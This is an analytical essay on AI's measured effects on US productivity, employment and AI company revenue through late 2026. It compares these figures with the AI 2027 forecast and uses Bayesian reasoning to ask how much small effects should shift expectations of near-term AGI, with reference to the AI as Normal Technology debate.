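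Productivity has grown faster since 2019 than it did in the twelve years before. But ChatGPT only appeared in late 2022, and Carollo and colleagues think the pickup mostly predates generative AI. Growth in total factor productivity doesn't clearly point to an AI effect either. It was 0.8% in 2025, slightly below its long-run average, and the figure for 2026 won't come out until 2027.

The third quarter of 2026 was stronger. Productivity rose at an annualised rate of 3.6%, because output grew by 3.7% while hours worked grew by only 0.1%, according to The Tribune. The Bureau of Labor Statistics published that figure when the estimate of GDP growth was still 3.4%. On 25 November the Bureau of Economic Analysis raised the estimate to 4.3%, the fastest growth in three years, as Khaleej Times' *US economy roars ahead in third quarter, inflation remains high in October* (2026) reports. Nonfarm business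 is about three quarters of GDP, so if the whole revision belongs there, it adds this much to productivity growth:

0.9 ÷ 0.75 = 1.2 percentage points

The quarterly rate would then be 4.8%, and growth over the year would be about 2.4%.

The revision is weak evidence of an AI boom. Software accounted for most of the upward revision to investment, mainly because of new estimates of software prices, according to The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026). If companies spend 10% more on software and statisticians decide that prices rose by 2% rather than 4%, real investment grows by about 8% instead of 6%, even though spending is the same. AI makes price changes harder to estimate, because when a program costs more after gaining an AI assistant, statisticians have to decide how much of the increase is inflation and how much reflects a better product.

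AI may also be raising GDP without making workers more productive. Business spending on equipment grew at an annualised rate of 21.8% in the third quarter. Consumer spending grew at 4.2%, and Khaleej Times attributes most of it to richer households, whose wealth had grown with the stock market. Both fit *AI 2027*, in which share prices and spending on data centres boom well before AI transforms other businesses.

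One rough estimate of AI's contribution comes from the model by Korinek and colleagues. They estimated that in mid-2026 people used AI in about 1.4% of all work. If it raised output on that work by 0.5 (in logarithms), and labour receives 60% of income, then AI had raised TFP by:

0.6 × 0.014 × 0.5 ≈ 0.4%

That averages only about a tenth of a percentage point a year since ChatGPT's release. Even if all of it had come in the past year, it would be smaller than normal year-to-year variation.

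### How many firms use AI, and how much

Every two weeks, the Census Bureau asks a sample of American businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. The share that said yes rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. At that pace, half of American firms would be using AI by late 2029.

Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that the Bureau has changed its question about AI use twice. Until November 2025 it asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services", and about 12% of firms with at least 250 employees said yes. It then asked about any business function, and by February about 30% of firms of that size said yes. Most of that jump probably came from the new wording, so joining the two series would greatly exaggerate how fast AI was spreading.

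In October 2026 the Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" because of an executive order. The new wording seems to have made little difference to the results. The next two were 24.2% and 25.0%.

The Census figure gives a two-person plumbing company the same weight as a bank, although large firms use AI more. As of early October, an average of 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI across recent surveys. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a study based on a more detailed version of the survey, found that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, but that these firms had 32% of all employees. It also found that 57% of the firms using AI did so in no more than three business functions.

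For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment. Although 69% of the firms used AI, executives used it for an average of only an hour and a half a week, less than 4% of a 40-hour week. With so little use, AI would have to be extraordinarily good to change how much an executive produces.

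The executives expected productivity to rise by 1.4% over the next three years, with output rising by 0.8% and employment falling by 0.7%. If they are right, only about half of the productivity gain will come from extra output. The rest will come from fewer jobs at those firms, and that part would add to GDP only if the people who lost or never got those jobs found other work. Employees, by contrast, expected employment at their firms to rise by 0.5%.

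Firms have predicted their own adoption well. Around the end of 2025 they expected 22% of firms to be using AI within six months, and the actual share in July and early August 2026 was between 21.5% and 22.4%. The Federal Reserve (2026) found that firms' adoption plans for the first half of 2025 had also been accurate. But it is easier for a firm to predict whether it will adopt AI than what effect AI will have, so this record is weak evidence for or against the forecast of 1.4%.

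### Effects on jobs

The best evidence that AI is already reducing employment concerns young people. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records of millions of workers from ADP, America's largest payroll company. They compared people of the same age in jobs that AI could affect greatly and jobs it could barely affect, and allowed for changes that hit a whole firm at once. From late 2022 to mid-2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs fell by 13% relative to the least exposed. Older workers in the same jobs saw no similar decline. In an August 2026 update, the economists put the gap at 19% but found no widespread displacement.

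A gap of that size can easily disappear in national figures. Suppose people aged 22 to 25 hold 8% of all jobs, and a fifth of those jobs are in the most exposed occupations. Even if every missing job were a net loss to the economy, total employment would be lower by:

0.08 × 0.2 × 0.19 ≈ 0.3%

Critics mostly accept the decline and dispute its cause. They point out that interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and that technology companies slowed their hiring after the pandemic boom. The Stanford team got similar results when it excluded technology firms, which answers part of this objection. But a bank could also have cut back on junior programmers in particular because it had hired too many in 2021, and comparing jobs within the bank wouldn't separate that from an effect of AI.

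In 2025, Martha Gimbel and colleagues at Yale's Budget Lab measured how quickly the mix of occupations across the whole workforce had changed since ChatGPT's release, and compared this with the early years of computers and the internet. The mix had changed only slightly faster, and the change had begun before ChatGPT. Their method would detect a broad upheaval, but it could miss a problem that affected only people in their early twenties.

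Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard had better data on who was using AI. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), they linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations, such as accounting, teaching and software development, to official records of pay and hours. They compared workers who had adopted chatbots with those who hadn't, before and after the chatbots arrived. Users saved about 3% of their time on average, but chatbots had no detectable effect on earnings or hours in any occupation. The estimates were precise enough to rule out an average effect larger than 1%.

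The Danish data end in 2024, when people mostly used AI by asking a chatbot questions. Denmark's labour laws also differ from America's. The study is strong evidence that the first two years of chatbots changed little, but it can't show whether coding agents are hurting young American programmers in 2026.

### From faster coding to more software

Programming is the work that AI has changed most, so it's the best place to see whether doing tasks faster leads to more output. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Downloads didn't rise correspondingly.

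To release software, someone has to decide what to build, review the code and fix what breaks, and AI may have sped up these steps much less than it sped up writing code. Developers may also have used AI to write things that few people wanted. In either case, measuring AI's value by the amount of code would greatly overestimate it.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, ran an experiment in early 2025 to see whether AI made programmers faster. It recruited 16 experienced developers, who chose 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well. METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The developers took 19% longer with AI, though they thought it had shortened their work by 20%.

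In a later METR study, developers were between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast with AI. METR thinks these figures are too low because developers who found AI most useful were less willing to join an experiment in which they sometimes couldn't use it. This problem gets worse as AI improves.

Staff at AI companies give much higher figures. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) cites an Anthropic survey with a median coding uplift of 2, meaning the typical respondent felt twice as fast. Answers ranged from a 30% speed-up to 700%. Another Anthropic survey, in April 2026, gave an average uplift of 4.

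| Source | Coding uplift |
|---|---|
| METR experiment, early-2025 tools | 0.84 |
| METR's later study | 1.04 to 1.2 |
| Anthropic staff, median, early 2026 | 2 |
| Anthropic staff, average, April 2026 | 4 |
| Kokotajlo's own estimate, mid-2026 | 2 |

METR's first experiment is a good reason to distrust what people say about their own speed, although Anthropic's engineers have newer models than METR's volunteers had and are better at using them. The volunteers thought they were 1.25 times as fast with AI when they were 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor in April, their true uplift was about 2.7.

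Even a true fourfold coding uplift would speed up research by much less than four times. An engineer who spends half her time coding would finish her work in 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625 of the time, so she would be only 1.6 times as fast overall, not counting any time spent waiting for experiments. *AI 2027* predicts an uplift of 1.9 for AI software research as a whole by the end of 2026, which is much harder to reach than a coding uplift of 1.9.

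### AI 2027's economic predictions and the outcomes

*AI 2027* gives two revenue figures for OpenBrain in 2026. Its revenue for the year is $35 billion, while its annualised revenue reaches $55 billion by the end of the year, which means that it would earn $55 billion over twelve months if sales stayed at their latest level. The two figures are consistent, because a company whose annualised revenue starts the year at $18 billion and triples steadily earns about $33 billion during that year.

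In the table, an asterisk marks figures that rest on unnamed sources.

| Measure | AI 2027 | Outcome by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | OpenAI: about $20 billion |
| Valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | OpenAI: October 2025 |
| Data-centre spending, 2025 | $400 billion | about $410 billion of capital spending at four companies |
| Annual revenue, 2026 | $35 billion | Anthropic: about $33 billion in nine months |
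| Annualised revenue, end of 2026 | $55 billion | third-quarter rate: Anthropic about $68 billion, OpenAI about $40 billion* |
| Valuation, 2026 | $2.5 trillion | OpenAI: $1.25 trillion*; Anthropic: seeking about $1.4 trillion |
| Share prices, 2026 | up 30% | gains, then a fall led by AI shares |
| Software research uplift, end of 2026 | 1.9 | behind pace in February; no direct measurement |

According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), Anthropic reported third-quarter revenue of about $17 billion, up 47% from the second quarter. Second-quarter revenue was up more than 140% from the first. These growth rates imply revenue of about $11.6 billion in the second quarter and a little under $5 billion in the first, for a three-quarter total of about $33 billion. Anthropic will therefore almost certainly beat the scenario's $35 billion.

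The $10 billion figure for OpenAI's third-quarter revenue comes from an anonymous source. That was nearly 50% more than in the second quarter, and another increase of that size would bring annualised revenue above $55 billion in the fourth. OpenAI and Anthropic have historically calculated revenue differently, so Anthropic's lead may be smaller than it looks.

Dina (2026), in *OpenAI valuation could reach $1.4tn in a $30bn bridge round*, put OpenAI's revenue far higher, at nearly $70 billion. That is hard to reconcile with $10 billion for the quarter. If sales grew steadily by 50% a quarter, OpenAI's September sales would have been equivalent to about $45 billion a year. The higher figure may include contracts that hadn't yet produced revenue, or it may be wrong.

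Valuations are well below those in *AI 2027*. OpenAI first sought $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion but reportedly raised $15 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Raises $15B At $1.25 Trillion Valuation*. The new valuation is still 47% above the one in March. Investors were therefore paying less for each dollar of revenue than *AI 2027* projected, perhaps because they doubted that the growth would last or that any one company would keep its lead.

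The $410 billion figure is the Financial Times' count of spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. It includes some spending unrelated to AI and leaves out every other company, so it supports the prediction only roughly. The Goldman Sachs estimate of $765 billion for 2026 suggests that spending has kept growing quickly.

### How the authors graded themselves

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project concluded that AI was progressing at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*. For each of the scenario's numerical predictions, the group estimated the actual pace as a fraction of the predicted one. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, and the scenario had the leading company at $500 billion two months later. OpenAI took six months to reach that valuation, so it moved at about a third of the predicted pace.

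The group then averaged the results by category, which gave between 58% and 66% depending on the method. Averaging the individual predictions instead gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The difference arose because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which had grown mostly on schedule. To see how much this can matter, suppose all seven scored 1 and the other eight, two in each of four categories, scored 0.5:

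average of predictions = (7 × 1 + 8 × 0.5) ÷ 15 ≈ 0.73

average of categories = (1 + 4 × 0.5) ÷ 5 = 0.6

The group preferred categories because it thinks AI's capability at a given level of computing power is far more uncertain than the amount of computing power. That seems reasonable, and the choice also produced the less flattering result. At 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, the takeoff that the scenario puts in 2027 would last from late 2027 to mid-2029.

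In August the group raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%, but it had also changed which predictions it graded, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that AI progress had sped up. It dropped the old predictions about test scores in mid-2025 and computing power in late 2025. *AI 2027* had predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. Dropping that prediction would by itself raise the average, while dropping computing predictions that were on schedule would tend to lower it, so the net effect is unclear.

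The grades also depend on the authors' judgements about their own work. METR estimates how long a task AI can complete with a given reliability, measuring length by the time a skilled person needs. On this measure, the group's grade was 1.04 against a typical simulation from its 2025 model, but 0.66 against the curve it had published, which contained an error. A reader who had relied on the published curve would regard 0.66 as the fair grade.

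The score for research uplift is weaker still. It compares the authors' present estimate of the uplift with their earlier prediction, and it was low mainly because they had lowered their estimate of the early-2025 uplift. They were probably right to lower it, but no outsider had measured either number.

The authors also graded most of their descriptive predictions as on pace. The scenario had put the leading American company three to nine months ahead of its rivals. One reader objected to the claim that the lead was zero to two months, because the authors hadn't named the leader. The authors published their full spreadsheet, and in August they admitted some clear misses, including a Chinese national AI project that didn't seem to have happened. An independent grader could still choose different predictions or weights and reach a noticeably different number.

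None of these grades covers the expectation that national figures would stay normal, because *AI 2027* gave no gradable numbers for them.

### Where AI has shown up first

AI companies' sales have grown far faster than national productivity. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was almost three times its level a year earlier, while productivity grew at its average rate. Together, OpenAI and Anthropic took in $27 billion in revenue that quarter, or $108 billion at an annual rate, about a third of 1% of American GDP. *AI 2027*'s *Compute Forecast* projects about that much revenue for a single company in 2027.

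This revenue doesn't add to GDP dollar for dollar. If a bank pays Anthropic $1 million and produces no more than before, Anthropic's contribution to GDP rises but the bank's falls by the same amount. National output grows only if the bank produces more, or if it needs fewer workers and those who leave produce something elsewhere. Some customers are also abroad.

Customers' gains could still be fairly large without anyone being able to prove it. If the customers were all American and gained three times what they pay, output would be about 1% higher than without AI. If most of that gain came in the past year, productivity would have grown by only a little over 1% without AI, which would be a poor year but not an extraordinary one. The reports from executives who saw no effect on productivity make gains that large less likely, although most of those executives answered before sales grew rapidly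 in 2026.

AI companies' figures have shown more change than national ones, as *AI 2027* expected, but the details fit the scenario less closely. Revenue has matched or beaten its predictions, while AI has sped up research less than it predicted. If AI were being used far more effectively for AI research than for other work, the reverse would be more likely. A company with a lead of zero to two months also has less freedom to keep its best models to itself than OpenBrain, which leads by three to nine months in the scenario.

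This is only weak evidence against the research-first ordering, because nobody has measured well how much AI helps with AI research. Coding agents are also both a popular product and the main way AI contributes to that research. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was earning an annualised $500 million by September 2025. When a lab sells such an agent to a software company, the revenue shows that AI is spreading through the economy, but the lab is selling the skill it most needs to automate its own research.

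## How much do small productivity effects tell us about timelines?

By late 2026, economists could find only small effects of AI on American productivity. This is some evidence against short timelines, but not enough to conclude that AI able to transform the world is decades away. Productivity figures also look normal at this stage of the *AI 2027* scenario, which weakens the evidence without eliminating it. Simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how strong the evidence is.

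### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the standard way to work out how much an observation should change someone's confidence in a hypothesis. It is easiest to use with odds:

odds afterwards = odds before × likelihood ratio

A probability of 30% equals odds of 3 to 7. If an observation is ten times as probable when the hypothesis is false as when it is true, the likelihood ratio is one tenth, and the observation reduces the odds to 3 to 70, a probability of about 4%.

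A hypothesis can become less probable even when it predicted the right result, if a competing hypothesis predicted that result with more confidence. *AI 2027* implied small effects on productivity in 2026, but so would almost any forecast that puts AGI in the 2050s.

### An illustration

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that timelines are short, meaning that AI able to transform the world arrives by 2030. If they are short, she thinks there is a 60% chance that AI automates AI research before most other work, as in *AI 2027*, and a 40% chance that it takes over a broad range of ordinary jobs first.

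Next she estimates how likely small effects are in each case. "Small" means that by the end of 2026 AI has caused no change big enough to stand out in national productivity figures. She puts the chance at 0.9 if research comes first, 0.5 if broad automation comes first, and 0.95 if timelines are long. In 1,000 imaginary worlds that match her beliefs, the outcomes are:

| Kind of world | Number | Small effects | Large effects |
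|---|---|---|---|
| Short timelines, research first | 180 | 162 | 18 |
| Short timelines, broad automation first | 120 | 60 | 60 |
| Long timelines | 700 | 665 | 35 |
| Total | 1,000 | 887 | 113 |

Effects are small in 887 worlds, and timelines are short in 222 of those, or 25%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

chance of small effects if timelines are short = (0.6 × 0.9) + (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.74

likelihood ratio = 0.74 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.78

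So after seeing small effects, she should lower her estimate from 30% to 25%. That change matters, but anyone who thought short timelines were worth preparing for at 30% would still prepare for them at 25%.

Almost all of the loss falls on scenarios where broad automation comes first, which drop from 12% to about 7%. Scenarios where research is automated first stay at about 18%, so their share of her short timelines rises from 60% to 73%. This shift follows from estimates she made beforehand. It can look like special pleading to a doubter, because the expected boom didn't come and she now puts more weight on the theory in which it comes late, but it is legitimate as long as she also accepts the overall fall from 30% to 25%.

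The result depends on how much of her 30% she gave to research first:

| Research-first share of short timelines | After small effects | After large effects |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18% | 81% |
| 20% | 21% | 78% |
| 60% | 25% | 69% |
| 100% | 29% | 46% |

Small productivity effects are almost irrelevant to someone who is sure that AI research will be automated before the wider economy changes much. They matter far more to someone who expects AGI by 2030 but thinks ordinary employers will feel AI's effects early. Two people with the same timeline can therefore reasonably react differently to the same productivity figures.

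Bayes' rule doesn't set the starting probability. With the same likelihoods, someone who began at 5% would end at 4%, and someone who began at 80% would end at 76%. After several years of the same data, they would still disagree widely. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, trace much of the debate over transformative AI to different views of how technology has changed in the past, rather than to technical disagreements about AI. If that's right, a productivity figure does little to resolve the disagreements that lead people to different starting probabilities.

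### Why a boom would be stronger evidence

A large effect on productivity would have raised the forecaster's estimate from 30% to 69%, a gain of 39 points against a loss of 5. The reason is that long timelines make small effects nearly certain. Observing them can then hurt short timelines only to the extent that short timelines had made them unlikely, which in her case wasn't much. A boom is rare if timelines are long, so the likelihood ratio has a small number on the bottom:

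likelihood ratio for a boom = 0.26 ÷ 0.05 = 5.2

The two possible changes balance once she allows for how likely each is. She expected small effects with a probability of 0.887 and large ones with a probability of 0.113, so her average estimate afterwards is:

(0.887 × 25%) + (0.113 × 69%) ≈ 30%

If forecasters expect future evidence to raise their confidence on average, they should raise it now. So a forecaster who would have counted a productivity boom in 2026 as evidence for short timelines must count the lack of one as at least slight evidence against them. She can avoid this only by saying beforehand that a boom wouldn't change her mind either.

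The boom would have made short timelines look much more likely, but it would have made the *AI 2027* story, in which the economy changes little and a lab works in secret, look slightly less likely. In the example, seeing large effects lowers the probability of "research first" from 18% to 16% and raises the probability of "broad automation first" from 12% to 53%.

The 5% chance of a boom under long timelines may also be too low. AI could cause a burst of productivity growth like the one that came with computers and the internet, and then level off well short of AGI. If the forecaster gave that kind of boom a 15% chance, large effects would raise her estimate only to 43%. A good year for productivity, like 2024, shouldn't count as an AI boom on its own, because the growth may have other causes.

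Economists don't all agree that the effects are small. Erik Brynjolfsson argued in early 2026 that a productivity take-off was finally visible. One of his reasons, as Fortune (2026) reported, was that a revision had cut estimated job growth for 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000 while the economy kept expanding at a healthy pace. The running review *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* also reported signs of AI gains in the national figures in a March 2026 update. The Federal Reserve Board's later review, which found only small effects, is a better summary of the evidence as a whole. But even a little doubt matters here. If the forecaster thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the statistics have missed a large effect, she should combine the two results:

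(0.9 × 25%) + (0.1 × 69%) ≈ 29%

A small chance that an unseen boom is under way cancels almost the whole reduction, because a boom would be so much more informative than her not seeing one.

### Choosing the numbers before looking

The research-first share has to reflect what a forecaster believed before the figures came out. Suppose he put it at 20%, saw small effects, and then claimed he had always expected AI to automate research first. His probability of short timelines would be 29% when it should be 21%. If he did this every time disappointing figures came out, his timelines would hardly ever change.

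To check whether forecasters already expected AI research to be automated before AI changed the economy, other people have to rely on what those forecasters wrote earlier. Kokotajlo argued in 2020 that economic growth might stay normal until after people had lost control of AI, and *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described research being automated first. Both came before the productivity figures of 2026, so neither was written to excuse them. But neither gave a probability that AI would spread through the economy first, and a single scenario can't supply one. Outsiders therefore can't tell how firmly the forecasters held the research-first view, and nobody can work out how much small productivity effects should have lowered their confidence in short timelines.

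Small effects also count for more as the predicted date gets closer. The forecaster's "short" timelines end in 2030, so each further year without a signal leaves less time for research to be automated and for the economy to respond. Suppose she gives these chances that effects stay small for another year, if they have been small until then:

| Year | Research first | Broad automation first | Long timelines | Chance of short timelines after another quiet year |
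|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.97 | 20% |
| 2028 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.97 | 11% |
| 2029 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.97 | 3% |

If she starts at 25% at the end of 2026, a quiet 2027 lowers her estimate by five percentage points. By 2029, a quiet year cuts the odds by about 70%. Multiplying by 0.78 every year would miss this growing effect. It would also treat the years as independent, although slow adoption in one year makes slow adoption in the next more likely. The later figures are informative because little time remains before 2030, which holds only if she keeps that date fixed.

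### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also expect AI's economic effects to come slowly, but for reasons unrelated to the automation of AI research. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) separates the invention of AI methods from the development of products, the decision to use them, and the changes in firms, laws and habits needed to benefit from them. Each step has its own limits on how fast it can happen. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI could matter as much as electricity, but that this would take decades.

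Electricity is also Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent, because its gains took nearly 40 years to appear in productivity figures after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. For AI, they cite a study that found 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024. Most used it so rarely that it was involved in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

They say their argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast. If economic effects take decades whatever the models can do, small effects in 2026 are about as likely when AGI is three years away as when it is thirty years away. Current productivity figures would then be almost useless for predicting when very capable AI will exist, so a reader who fully accepted the argument would not change the forecaster's 30%.

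Narayanan and Kapoor drew a similar conclusion after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Many people found the model disappointing and became more interested in their essay, AI as Normal Technology. In their newsletter, which now has the same name, they called this reaction strange. They had never predicted that AI's abilities would stop improving, so neither a weak release nor a breakthrough should change whether people accept their view.

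Their view does count against short timelines if those mean that AI will have transformed the world by 2030, rather than that AI will be able to by then. But the evidence against short timelines in that sense is the history of electricity and other technologies, which was available long before 2026. That history belongs in a forecaster's starting estimate, and she would be counting it twice if she also used it to treat the latest productivity figures as stronger evidence against short timelines.

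The computer precedent is also subject to selection bias. Commentators on AI often repeat Robert Solow's 1987 remark, quoted by Fortune (2026), that "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." People remember it because the gains from computers eventually appeared. Technologies that never produced measurable gains are much less famous, so a list of well-known cases makes small early effects look like a better sign of later gains than they are.

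### What the two camps agree on

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor joined Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen in writing *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* for Asterisk. All five agreed that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best people can, but faster and more cheaply. Before then, they expect industries to hand tasks over to AI gradually. Automating part of AI research would speed up the research only moderately, because the parts not yet automated would limit the overall pace.

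They also agreed that in early 2029 the world will probably look basically the same as when they wrote. None of them would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight on an ordinary website by the end of that year. All five thought AI might beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, so the camps don't differ over test scores either. Larsen and Kapoor had attended a two-day workshop that July to look for strongly held disagreements about the near future, and they were surprised when the effort failed.

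This is good evidence that the likelihood ratio is fairly close to 1, though the agreement about 2029 is weaker evidence than it seems. The ratio depends on what happens if timelines are short. The authors of *AI 2027* were giving an overall forecast, and they themselves thought strong AGI would probably arrive after 2029. (Their medians were then 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2033 for Larsen and 2035 for Lifland.) Suppose someone gives AGI by 2030 a 45% chance and thinks early 2029 would look normal in only 30% of those cases, but in 95% of the others:

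(0.45 × 0.30) + (0.55 × 0.95) ≈ 66%

That person would also say that early 2029 will probably look normal, but a normal 2029 would be strong evidence against his short timelines. The agreement that AI stays normal until strong AGI is more useful because it's about the order of events, whatever their dates. A footnote to that agreement gives the *AI 2027* view that AI might stop being a normal technology somewhat earlier, especially if the last stretch before strong AGI is long.

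The camps disagree about where strong AGI would come from. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts *AI 2027*, in which a lab builds superintelligence in relative isolation, with Narayanan and Kapoor's account, in which research and real-world use advance each other. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, slow adoption delays the economic benefits and also deprives developers of the experience they need to improve AI. Small productivity effects would then be a modest reason to expect slower progress, even though they are weak evidence about what today's models can do.

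This is also why evidence from inside the labs would be more useful than another year of productivity figures. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay, says the two sides disagree most about whether AI will start a self-improvement loop within two to ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves such a loop. The joint essay called for new measures that could show early which future is coming.

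Gradual effects are also weak evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical essay, accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. The likelihood ratio supports that objection, because if little economic change in 2026 is very likely under both *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*, observing it gives little support to either.

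### Does slow adoption show that AI lacks important abilities?

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel interprets the same figures very differently. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), he argued that large companies were failing to transform their work with AI because it couldn't do most of that work, not because their managers were stodgy. Patel spent perhaps a hundred hours building small AI tools to tidy transcripts and pick out clips for his podcast. He rated the results five out of ten, and the tools didn't improve with practice as a human editor would.

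Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by letting each student try once, sending them away at the first mistake, and giving written notes to the next student. Researchers call the missing ability continual learning. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn a white-collar job as easily as a person does.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel dismissed the diffusion lag as "cope", a comforting excuse. Companies hire people all the time, even though a new employee takes months to learn the job and may be bad at it. A truly human-level AI could read a company's messages and files in minutes, and the company could copy one that had already proved itself. He therefore expects companies to adopt such an AI faster than they hire people. He concludes that if companies aren't buying AI labour on a huge scale, it must be much less capable than human labour.

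Scott Alexander's *My AI Opinions*, in Astral Codex Ten, defines the "diffusion gap" as the time between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI actually doing half of them. Patel's argument implies a very short gap, while Narayanan and Kapoor's implies a long one. Small economic effects are compatible with almost any level of AI ability if the gap is 20 years, but if it is six months, they show that AI can't yet do most office jobs.

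Patel's reading makes small effects more informative because it removes the main reason for expecting them when powerful AI is close. The forecaster could put this into her example by lowering the chance of small effects from 0.9 to 0.5 if research comes first, and from 0.5 to 0.2 if broad automation does. (These numbers are invented too.) Then:

chance of small effects if timelines are short = (0.6 × 0.5) + (0.4 × 0.2) = 0.38

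likelihood ratio = 0.38 ÷ 0.95 = 0.4

Her estimate would fall from 30% to 15%, three times as large a drop as before, without any change in the data.

But AI's lack of an ability today isn't evidence that it will still lack it in 2029. *AI 2027* also describes the agents of 2025 and 2026 as unreliable. Patel's argument from present weakness to long timelines assumes that AI's usefulness will grow gradually, so that AI three years from AGI would already be doing a lot of paid work. But elsewhere in the same essay, he says that a disproportionate share of the value in knowledge work comes from the very best people, so AI's impact might be "quite explosive" once it matches them. If that's true, AI could be fairly close to AGI and still produce little, and 0.5 would be too low.

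Forecasters who expect AI research to be automated first also have a reply to Patel's argument. An AI might automate AI research without being able to learn an accountant's job, then discover how to make AI that can. Patel finds this very implausible, because the AI would have to solve a problem that people have failed to solve for most of a century while lacking a learning ability that children have. He also points out that labs pay to train AI to use web browsers, spreadsheets and slides, which would waste money if an automated researcher were about to make that training unnecessary. This is a fair point about what the labs expect, though a lab that needs revenue next year might pay for the training anyway.

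Patel put the argument to Dario Amodei in a 2026 interview. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* (2026), Amodei answered that adoption is fast but not infinitely fast, and that a supplier still has to do a lot of selling. The two positions are closer than they sound, because an adoption lag of one or two years would be very short compared with electricity's but could still cover the whole period from the superhuman coder to superintelligence in *AI 2027*.

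Patel relied more on AI companies' revenue than on national productivity, and that revenue has grown a great deal since he wrote. In December 2025 he said it was four orders of magnitude below what companies would pay for human-level AI, which he put in the trillions of dollars a year, and he noted that knowledge workers earn tens of trillions. This exaggerated the gap even then, because OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning roughly $30 billion a year, about three orders of magnitude below a $30 trillion wage bill. By the third quarter of 2026 they were earning $108 billion at an annual rate.

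He had expected revenue in the hundreds of billions by 2030. In July 2026, Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thought the two companies were on track to pass $200 billion in annualized revenue by the end of the year (*What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin, 2026). Yet Wiblin had seen no progress on continual learning. As far as he could tell, coding agents became useful because developers used more data and computing power, and the models made fewer mistakes at each step of a long task. AI evidently didn't need to learn on the job to become worth far more to customers, although Wiblin found that it still struggled with messy work such as running a business.

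Someone who thought in 2025 that low revenue indicated missing abilities should therefore have shortened their timelines somewhat in 2026. The national productivity figures barely reflected the change.

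## Can these forecasts be refuted, and by what?

A forecaster who expects ordinary productivity figures until AI automates AI research already has an explanation for ordinary figures. That explanation may be right, but if she would also have one for any other result, people could learn nothing about the future from her forecast.

### Three ideas from the philosophy of science

Karl Popper argued in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934) that a scientific theory must rule out some possible observations. Einstein's theory of gravity implied that the Sun would bend starlight by a particular angle, so astronomers who photographed the solar eclipse of 1919 could have refuted it by measuring a different angle. A horoscope that predicts a challenging month rules out very little, because almost every month is challenging in some way.

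Forecasts stated as probabilities are harder to refute. Someone who gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2030 hasn't ruled out either outcome. Popper's answer was that people should decide beforehand how improbable a result must be to count as a refutation. If a forecaster gives AGI a 95% chance of arriving by 2040 and it doesn't arrive by then, most people would say she was wrong. They can also judge her whole record. If only half of the events she calls 90% likely happen, she is overconfident, even though no single miss proves it.

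The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in 1906 that no experiment tests one hypothesis alone, and the philosopher W. V. Quine later extended the point to all knowledge. A prediction follows from a theory together with auxiliary hypotheses, which connect the theory to what people observe. If the prediction fails, the theory or at least one auxiliary hypothesis is false, but nobody can tell which from logic alone. In the 1840s, for example, Uranus wasn't moving as Newton's laws implied. Urbain Le Verrier kept the laws, gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets, and calculated where an eighth would have to be. In 1846 astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within about a degree of that position.

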